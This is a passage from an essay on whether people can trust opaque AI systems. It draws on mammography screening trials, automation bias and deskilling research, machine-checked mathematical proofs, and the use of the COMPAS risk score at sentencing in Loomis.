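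Screening found 29 per cent more cancers in the AI-supported group (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent), and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and the result narrowly met that test.

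The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because roughly two thirds of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening rather than from fewer cancers appearing later. Radiologists working with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with AI and 93 without). If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been about 78 per cent.

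Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, so the women gained time. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. But the AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, against 6 in the control group, and no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the non-invasive kind that causes most worry about overtreatment. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnie in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team plans to study the next screening round, which should make the balance of benefit and harm clearer. None of the published results covers deaths from breast cancer.

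Even so, a health service could reasonably conclude from MASAI that using this program in this way saves a lot of work and doesn't make screening worse, and it could do so without anyone understanding the program.

### London's argument for tested accuracy

Alex John London begins his case for accepting this kind of evidence with drugs that doctors already prescribe. Doctors used aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for half a century, and why it works remains uncertain.

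London accepts that some experts should be able to explain their decisions. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand, because engineers know the relevant causes well enough to calculate the loads. Medical knowledge is far less complete, so a plausible explanation may be wrong. His most telling example is radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent breast cancer from returning. Having this explanation made their mistake harder to notice, and many women had more drastic surgery than they needed before trials showed that the theory was false.

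He also denies that replacing a doctor with a model exchanges an open process for a closed one. An experienced radiologist who thinks a shadow looks wrong may not be able to say why, and any reason given afterwards may not be the real one. Researchers can at least run a model on thousands of old images and count its mistakes. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own predictive ability and undervalue statistical methods. Anyone who chooses a more understandable but less accurate method that misses more cancers has to justify the harm to those patients.

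London's argument is conditional on restricting each system to the task for which testing has established its accuracy, comparing it with ordinary care in trials, and continuing to audit it after doctors start to use it. The argument therefore supports demanding a different kind of evidence, and does not justify a hospital buying an opaque program on the basis of a sales brochure.

Some philosophers reply that a doctor who can't explain a decision treats the patient with less respect. This objection is reasonable when a model chooses a treatment but weaker for a recall, because the next step is a further examination and, if necessary, a biopsy, in which a pathologist looks at the tissue itself. The patient soon gets a reason that does not depend on the model. A woman who is cleared by screening gets no such check. If the model's score was too low and the only radiologist who read her images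 also missed the tumour, she may not find out until she feels a lump.

### Shortcuts, new machines and new versions

The comparison with lithium is weak in one respect, because lithium is the same substance in every hospital, while a model's accuracy depends on images that vary with the machine, its settings and the people being screened. A model may also have learned something other than what its designers intended.

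Shortcut learning means that a model relies on features that correlate with the right answer in its training data but have nothing to do with the disease. John Zech and colleagues demonstrated the risk with chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). About a third of the X-rays from one New York hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from another institution. A network could therefore improve its guesses by identifying where an image came from, and the researchers found that networks could do this almost perfectly. One clue was the small metal token that staff place in the corner of an X-ray. A network trained on images from both institutions did clearly worse on images from a third.

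If most of the cancers in a mammogram model's training data came from a specialist hospital with one make of machine, the model might learn to treat the look of that machine's images as a sign of cancer. It would do well on held-back images from the same hospitals, which developers usually test on first, but poorly at a clinic that images every woman on that make of machine.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a related case, a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, but a doctor who used it to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Caruana preferred an interpretable model, in which a person could see the asthma rule and change it. London argues instead that the network predicted who dies under current care, and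 that nobody should have used it to decide who needs care. He is right, but someone had to notice the problem first, and it is much easier to notice in a model whose rules a doctor can read.

The MASAI trial does not rule out problems in other settings. It used one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden, in a screening programme that recalls few women by international standards, and it did not record ethnicity. The manufacturer had calibrated the software to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but only 7.2 per cent received one, which is a small sign that scores shift with the population.

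Results from elsewhere are encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the national programme introduced AI, while false alarms fell. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may account for some of the gain. Still, such consistent results would be surprising if the models depended mainly on the peculiarities of one hospital's images.

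Clinics can guard against shortcuts through local validation and monitoring, neither of which requires understanding the model. Before using a model, a clinic runs it on its own past mammograms, for which it already knows who developed cancer, and uses the results to set the threshold for a second reading. It then tracks recalls, cancers found and interval cancers, and repeats the test whenever it changes its machines or software.

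New software versions are a good reason to repeat the testing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the MASAI trial, 1.7, with the newer 2.1 on Norwegian data. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. For interval cancers, the shares were almost the same (45.0 and 44.5 per cent). The update looks like an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second reader, and MASAI did not test the newer version.

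Interval cancers take two years to appear, and the definitive result on version 1.7 arrived when a newer version already existed. Waymo's updates illustrate the same limit of outcome evidence. Monitoring can catch some faults sooner. A sudden change in the share of examinations that score 10 would show up within days, so a clinic could see it without waiting for any woman to fall ill. But a fault that gives low scores to one uncommon kind of tumour would barely change that share and could go unnoticed for years.

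### Does a doctor's review help?

Many people accept opaque programs in medicine because a doctor checks the output. The MASAI trial offers some support for this reasoning. Radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women with the extra-high-risk flag, despite the instruction to recall them unless the flag was obviously wrong. Recalling everyone the program scored 10 would have sent 3,800 women for further tests, more than three times as many as the radiologists sent. Without the radiologists, the screening programme would have needed a much stricter threshold to avoid being overwhelmed by false alarms.

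Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing the program without a human reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI with one radiologist found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists did, and that AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. Even when AI read alone, two radiologists met to discuss the cases it flagged and decided whether to recall the woman. The study suggests that people may not be needed for the first look at an image, but it gives no evidence that they can be left out of deciding what to do about a suspicious one.

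Research on other tasks gives more reason for doubt. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, which allows comparison across studies with different scales. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

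A company selling an AI program that assists readers can truthfully say that it improves their performance, but a hospital also needs to know whether the program would have done better alone.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the start. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments with the same design:

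| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has got it wrong. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews are equally bad at judging which of the AI's verdicts to reject. If that is right, human review will become less useful as the models improve, which is roughly what Licklider expected of the partnership between people and computers.

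Human-AI combinations also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing among fixed options, as in reading a mammogram. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, although the positive average for creative tasks was not. Showing people an explanation of the AI's output, or its level of confidence, made no significant difference on average. This counts against the hope that explanations will make reviewers more effective, and it fits London's argument.

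Results differed very widely between the experiments behind these averages, and many of the participants were students or paid online workers rather than specialists. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the machine in advance. MASAI did something similar when it used the score to set how many people would read an examination, so the negative average may not apply well to it.

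*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) adds that experiments often give people too little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. The MASAI results fit this idea, since the increase in cancers found was about 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women and 29 per cent in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from seeing what happened to the women they recalled, but this is only a guess because the confidence intervals overlap a great deal.

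### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can stop a reviewer from catching errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion with the help of what they believed was an AI system. Its suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

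| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably overstates the problem in one respect, because some of the 12 cases may have been harder. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not measure how the same radiologists performed without suggestions.

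A newer study from the University of Nottingham fills that gap. Ten readers from the British screening programme read mammograms unaided and then with a commercial AI program. They had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, published in July 2026. On the 14 cancers that the program failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images very slightly less closely (0.44 fixations a second against 0.47).

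The readers coped much better with false alarms. On healthy women whom the program had wrongly marked, they were right more often with AI than without it (39 against 21 per cent). The main danger therefore seems to be a tumour that the program fails to mark. This would also explain why MASAI's radiologists could reject most of the program's strongest warnings and still be vulnerable to automation bias. Readers can examine a mark and dismiss it, but nothing prompts them to look again at a tumour the program has missed.

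The Nottingham test set contained far more AI errors (28 in 60 cases) than a clinic would see, so it shows what happens when the program is wrong, not whether it helps overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a study of 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, readers were more accurate with AI than without it. Both findings can be true if the program is right often enough.

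Thomas Dratsch, the lead author of the 2023 experiment, suggested to RSNA, the American radiology society, that showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions might reduce the bias. MASAI's rule that radiologists read the images before switching on the marks is also a sensible precaution, but only a partial one, because a radiologist who has already seen a score of 2 does not judge the images independently.

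### Loss of skill

A reviewer who works with AI every day may also become worse at the task. Bainbridge expected this of industrial operators, and the best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI routinely in late 2021. They looked only at the 1,443 examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before and after the change. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. HMP Global Learning Network gives a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

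One reason for caution is that the drop is large for three months. The patients before and after were different people, and something else at the centres may have changed too. The paper acknowledges the limits of its observational design, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Even if it was, the doctors may have paid less attention when the AI was off without having lost any skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, finds that study's results reassuring. There is too little evidence to settle whether using AI erodes doctors' skills.

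Breast screening programmes need people who can read the images when the AI fails. In the MASAI trial, software failures left 342 examinations without an AI analysis, so radiologists gave them the standard reading. That was easy while the same radiologists were also reading half of the women's mammograms without AI. It might be much harder for a programme that has relied on AI for ten years and employs fewer radiologists as a result.

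### When a reviewer adds errors

A short calculation shows how a conscientious reviewer can make an accurate system worse. Suppose that an AI errs in 5 per cent of cases. A reviewer corrects 40 per cent of its errors but also overturns 3 per cent of its right answers. In 1,000 cases:

- The AI makes 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 20 of them and leaves 30.
- The AI gets 950 cases right. The reviewer overturns 28.5 of them.
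- The total is 58.5 errors, or 5.85 per cent.

The reviewer catches a good share of the errors and seldom interferes with a right answer, yet the error rate rises from 5 to 5.85 per cent. The right answers are so numerous that even a small rate of mistaken corrections outweighs the useful ones. In general, if e is the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and o the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns:

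error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

Review reduces errors only if this is less than e, which means:

o < ec ÷ (1 − e)

With these figures, the break-even rate is 0.05 × 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 2.1 per cent, so a reviewer who overturned 2 per cent of the right answers would help slightly. If the AI erred in only 1 per cent of cases, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.4 per cent. Automation bias leads a reviewer to defer to the AI, and so to overturn fewer right answers but also correct fewer wrong ones. A reviewer who always agrees with the AI adds cost without changing any results.

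The formula also shows where review is useful. Only 338 women in MASAI's AI group had a cancer found at screening, so at least nine in ten of the 3,800 who scored 10 did not. If every score of 10 led to a recall, most of the recalls would be false alarms, and a radiologist would almost certainly do better. Low scores are nearly always correct in indicating no cancer, so a reviewer who made even a few mistakes could make the results worse. This supports giving people the cases in which the machine is least reliable, a method that also has uses outside medicine.

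But the formula counts every error equally, which is wrong for screening. A needless recall means an anxious week or two and perhaps a biopsy, while a missed cancer can be fatal. Suppose that one woman in 1,000 with a low score has cancer and that a radiologist would catch half of these cancers. If all errors count the same, the review does more harm than good once the radiologist wrongly recalls more than 0.05 per cent of the healthy women. If a missed cancer counts as much as 20 needless recalls, the limit rises to about 1 per cent, which a careful radiologist might well meet. No trial can determine whether 20 is the right number. Health authorities choose such a number, at least implicitly, whenever they set a threshold, and they could publish it even when people cannot follow how the model works.

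Accountability is also a reason to keep a radiologist, separate from error rates. A woman whose cancer was missed can ask the radiologist who cleared her to explain the decision, and can complain if the explanation is poor. That accountability is worth something only if the radiologist had enough time to look properly and the freedom to disagree with the score. Radiologists who have only a few seconds to confirm each low score are in much the same position as Elish's operators, who take the blame for a system they had little chance to correct.

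## Mathematical proofs written by AI and checked by machine

To check an AI program's reading of a mammogram, a radiologist has to read the mammogram again. A mathematical proof, by contrast, contains the reasons for its conclusion, so a reader with enough skill and time can check it line by line. If the author writes it in a suitable formal language, a computer can check it instead.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that came largely from an unreleased model. If a machine has checked a proof, people hardly need to inspect the model to know whether the theorem is true. But more than half of the main results were published without machine checking, and checking does little to help people understand why a theorem is true.

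### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians skip steps that they expect other specialists to fill in, and errors can hide in the gaps. A formal proof skips nothing. It breaks the argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI in mathematics, explains. Much of the recent work uses a programming language called Lean. A formal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even would go roughly like this:

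1. The author defines "even": a whole number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself.
2. The author states the claim: for any whole numbers m and n, if both are even, then m + n is even.
3. Since m is even, it equals a + a for some whole number a. Since n is even, it equals b + b for some whole number b. The author proposes a + b as the number that gives m + n when added to itself.
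4. The author replaces m + n with (a + a) + (b + b), then uses the rules for reordering and regrouping sums to turn this into (a + b) + (a + b).
5. A small program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from a definition, a permitted rule or an earlier theorem. If the author had proposed a × b in step 3, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof. Confidence in the proof therefore rests on a program that specialists can read, even if a model with billions of weights found the proof. Specialists can also write a second kernel to guard against bugs in the first. In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of a 1979 conjecture in complexity theory, and three independently written checkers accepted it, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

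An author can still cheat by using Lean's keyword "sorry", which marks a gap in a proof and lets the rest of the file run, or by adding an assumption as an extra axiom. Both are easy to search for, so a proper check rules them out.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI put the manuscripts in a public repository on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

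*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. It puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent, or roughly 156 problems, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third.

The best-supported of the famous results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of 1/2. The model's 199-page proof shows that no zero has a real part above 7/8, whereas mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing region. The proof passed a check in Lean, which someone outside OpenAI has repeated. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's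 shared library, so Leech and colleagues think it would be hard to rig.

Other results are less secure. One is a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts on 7 October because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others.

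Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts do not give an error rate, because there is no sign that anyone has read them all. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the proofs that lack a Lean version. The success of the checked proofs is weak evidence about these, because nobody can formalise a proof with a gap until they have filled it. The unchecked manuscripts may well contain more than their share of faulty proofs.

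Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much to trust the model's next unchecked proof. The 372 problems are about 9 per cent of those posed, but OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so this figure isn't the model's success rate.

Human review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it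 straight in the bin.

Responsibility for mistakes clearly lies with OpenAI. When it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier and smaller release, the company credited the arguments to its model but took responsibility for their correctness. That was easier to promise for ten results, each with a Lean proof, than for the hundreds it released in October. A company representative said that about half of those went out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

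### Whether the statement is the right one

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose the definition of "even" in the example had carelessly allowed fractions, so that a number is even if it equals some fraction added to itself. Then 7 would be even, since it equals 3.5 + 3.5. The kernel would accept a proof that every whole number is even, because the proof would be valid under that definition. Such mistakes are common enough that *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, invites corrections of "misformalisations".

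Checking a statement usually takes much less work than checking a proof, but it takes someone who knows the subject. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. This is part of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists compared about a million lines of Lean with the problem and said they were satisfied.

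Peter Woit, of Columbia University's mathematics department, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence the model proved, unless the proof also establishes further properties. Running the kernel again could not settle this, because the disagreement is over what the problem requires.

The readable paper that accompanies a Lean proof may also differ from what the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with an incorrect proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the original expression is 1. They asked the chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors,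 (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's best-known result, a proof from September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and reaches its result by a different calculation. They claim only that the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper's proof, not that the paper is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

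That reply is plausible, and it doesn't undermine the theorem. But it means the paper has the same weakness as an after-the-fact explanation of an opaque model. Anyone who builds on one of the paper's intermediate steps needs to check that step separately.

Papers written by people also contain errors. When the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

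### Proofs that nobody can survey

Philosophers have argued about such proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and that if a map containing one of these needed five colours, a smaller map would too. There can therefore be no smallest map that needs five colours. A computer spent more than 1,000 hours checking the arrangements, far more work than any person could repeat by hand.

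Thomas Tymoczko, a philosopher at Smith College, argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read all of it and see that the conclusion follows. A crucial part of the four-color proof depended instead on the reliability of a computer, which has to be judged from experience, as claims in physics are. He thought relying on a computer was uncomfortably similar to the practice of imaginary Martian mathematicians who so revere a genius named Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

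Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but that their being able to survey it is not part of what makes it a proof. A computer gives them a new way to find out, much as pencil and paper once did. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and therefore on evidence that whoever did them was reliable. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups supports this reply, since people wrote it but, according to Quanta Magazine, no human had ever fully understood all of it.

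Formal verification has further weakened Tymoczko's comparison. Simon's followers have only his word, whereas a proof checker's kernel follows published rules and anyone can rerun it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, including the part that had been done by computer. Some reliance on experience remains because a chip can fail, but once several independent checkers have agreed, the risk of error is smaller than in most human refereeing.

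In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston, a leading geometer of his time, argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding. He also argued that the unease about Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. People wanted to know why four colours are enough, and better checking cannot supply that explanation.

Thurston also described proving a rapid series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. His papers were hard for outsiders to follow, and within a few years other mathematicians had largely left the field because they thought he would soon finish it. He later put more effort into explaining his methods and leaving work for others. A release of 722 hard-to-read manuscripts could drive mathematicians away from many fields at once.

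The most extreme case so far is a claimed proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had found it while working with the company's AI model, Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable explanation. The organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib expressed confidence in the proof, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The Clay institute's rules for its prize require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

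A true theorem is still useful to people who don't understand its proof. Many results in number theory begin by assuming something about the zeros of the zeta function, and a checked proof of that assumption lets mathematicians drop it. Explanations may follow. Within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, outside groups were using AI agents to write readable accounts of it. But explanations may take a long time or never come. A shorter proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1997, still needed a computer to check 633 arrangements.

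### Learning from a chess program

Thurston's aim would be easier to meet if people could extract what a machine has learned and teach it to other people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They looked for concepts in the form of patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguish the plans it prefers from those it rejects. They kept the patterns that human games did not seem to explain and that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples.

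Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions chosen to illustrate these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four improved, which is encouraging because players this strong have little left to learn from ordinary coaching. But four players are too few to establish how much others would benefit or how long the benefit would last. The grandmasters learned from examples, not from a stated principle, so a player may learn to sense the right move without being able to say why, and part of the skill would remain opaque.

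Chess also shows how partnerships between people and machines can change as the machines improve. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, organised a match in which he and Veselin Topalov could both consult computers. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of either partner.

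That advantage has largely disappeared. Engines became so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake, the same pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found in other tasks. Mixed teams survive mainly in correspondence chess, which allows engines, and nearly all games between its leading players end in draws. That leaves very little room for a person to make a difference, though people may still contribute something, since perfect play by both sides may lead to a draw anyway.

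### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

A chess engine's move has no equivalent of a Lean proof. If it forces checkmate in three, a patient player can confirm that by trying every reply. If the engine prefers a quiet move because of what may happen 30 moves later, the player can do little more than ask another engine. Other tasks differ in the same way:

| Output | How people can check it | What the check leaves open |
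|---|---|---|
| Two factors of a large number | Multiply them | Nothing, if the aim was to find factors |
| A school timetable | Look for clashes | Whether a better timetable exists |
| A formal proof | Run the kernel | Whether the statement says what its author meant |
| A mammogram read as clear | Read it again, or wait two years | A tumour that both readers missed |
| A driverless car's decision to pull out | Watch what happens | Whether it was safe or merely lucky |

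A claim that something exists is often easy to check, because the system can produce an example. It is usually much harder to check a claim that something does not exist, such as a better timetable or a tumour, unless the system can supply a proof. The check must also come in time. A self-driving car has to pull out before anyone can examine its decision, so trust in it depends on the outcomes of earlier trips. Software falls between these cases, because tests can be quick but cover only some of the situations a program will meet.

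When a complete check is easy, a buyer has little reason to reject an opaque system, and should ask for outputs in a form that allows the check. This may require more from the supplier than an explanation would. For example, a school could insist that a timetabling program list every teacher's hours, so that anyone can look for clashes, without asking how the program made the timetable.

For many important decisions, though, nobody can write down in advance what a correct answer would be. Two judges may agree on every fact about an offender and still disagree about the sentence, and there is no formal statement of the right sentence for a kernel to check.

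## Risk scores for defendants and borrowers

Courts and lenders use scores to predict whether a person will commit another crime or repay a loan. When the formula is secret, people cannot tell whether they were scored correctly. For defendants, a short list of rules about age, sex and criminal record predicts about as well as a leading commercial product, so the evidence is against the common defence that open scores would be less accurate than opaque ones. European courts have given borrowers a right to an explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether such a right sets a higher standard for machines than for people.

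### A sentence informed by a secret formula

The best-known ruling on such a score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe product that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of offending before trial, of offending again, and of violence. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

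Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether his scores were accurate. He also objected that a score based on group data cannot justify an individual's sentence, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

The court rejected all these arguments. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, including his 12 earlier arrests, and he could have challenged any wrong answer. The judge had seen the same report. The court also held that a score can contribute to an individual sentence if it is one factor among several, and that accounting for sex makes the predictions more accurate, although the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS did so.

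This answer covers mistakes in the inputs but not in the formula. If the report had listed 12 arrests instead of two, Loomis could have pointed out the error, but he could not have said how much it had raised his scores. A score is also no more reliable when the judge knows as little about it as the defendant does.

The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains the scores must warn the judge that:

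- Northpointe keeps the weighting of the factors secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies suggest that COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody has yet validated COMPAS on offenders in Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. The trial judge said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well be right, but nobody can check by repeating the hearing without the scores.

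Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) argued that the court had failed to protect defendants' rights. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

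### Whether secrecy bought accuracy

Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model with only four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) used records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether defendants would offend again within two years. COMPAS was right in 65.4 per cent of cases, and a standard statistical formula with seven inputs was right in 66.6 per cent. A version with only two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions, did almost exactly as well as COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* More sophisticated methods did no better.

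None of these figures is impressive. About 45 per cent of the defendants in the Broward data were arrested again, so predicting that none would be would have been right about 55 per cent of the time.

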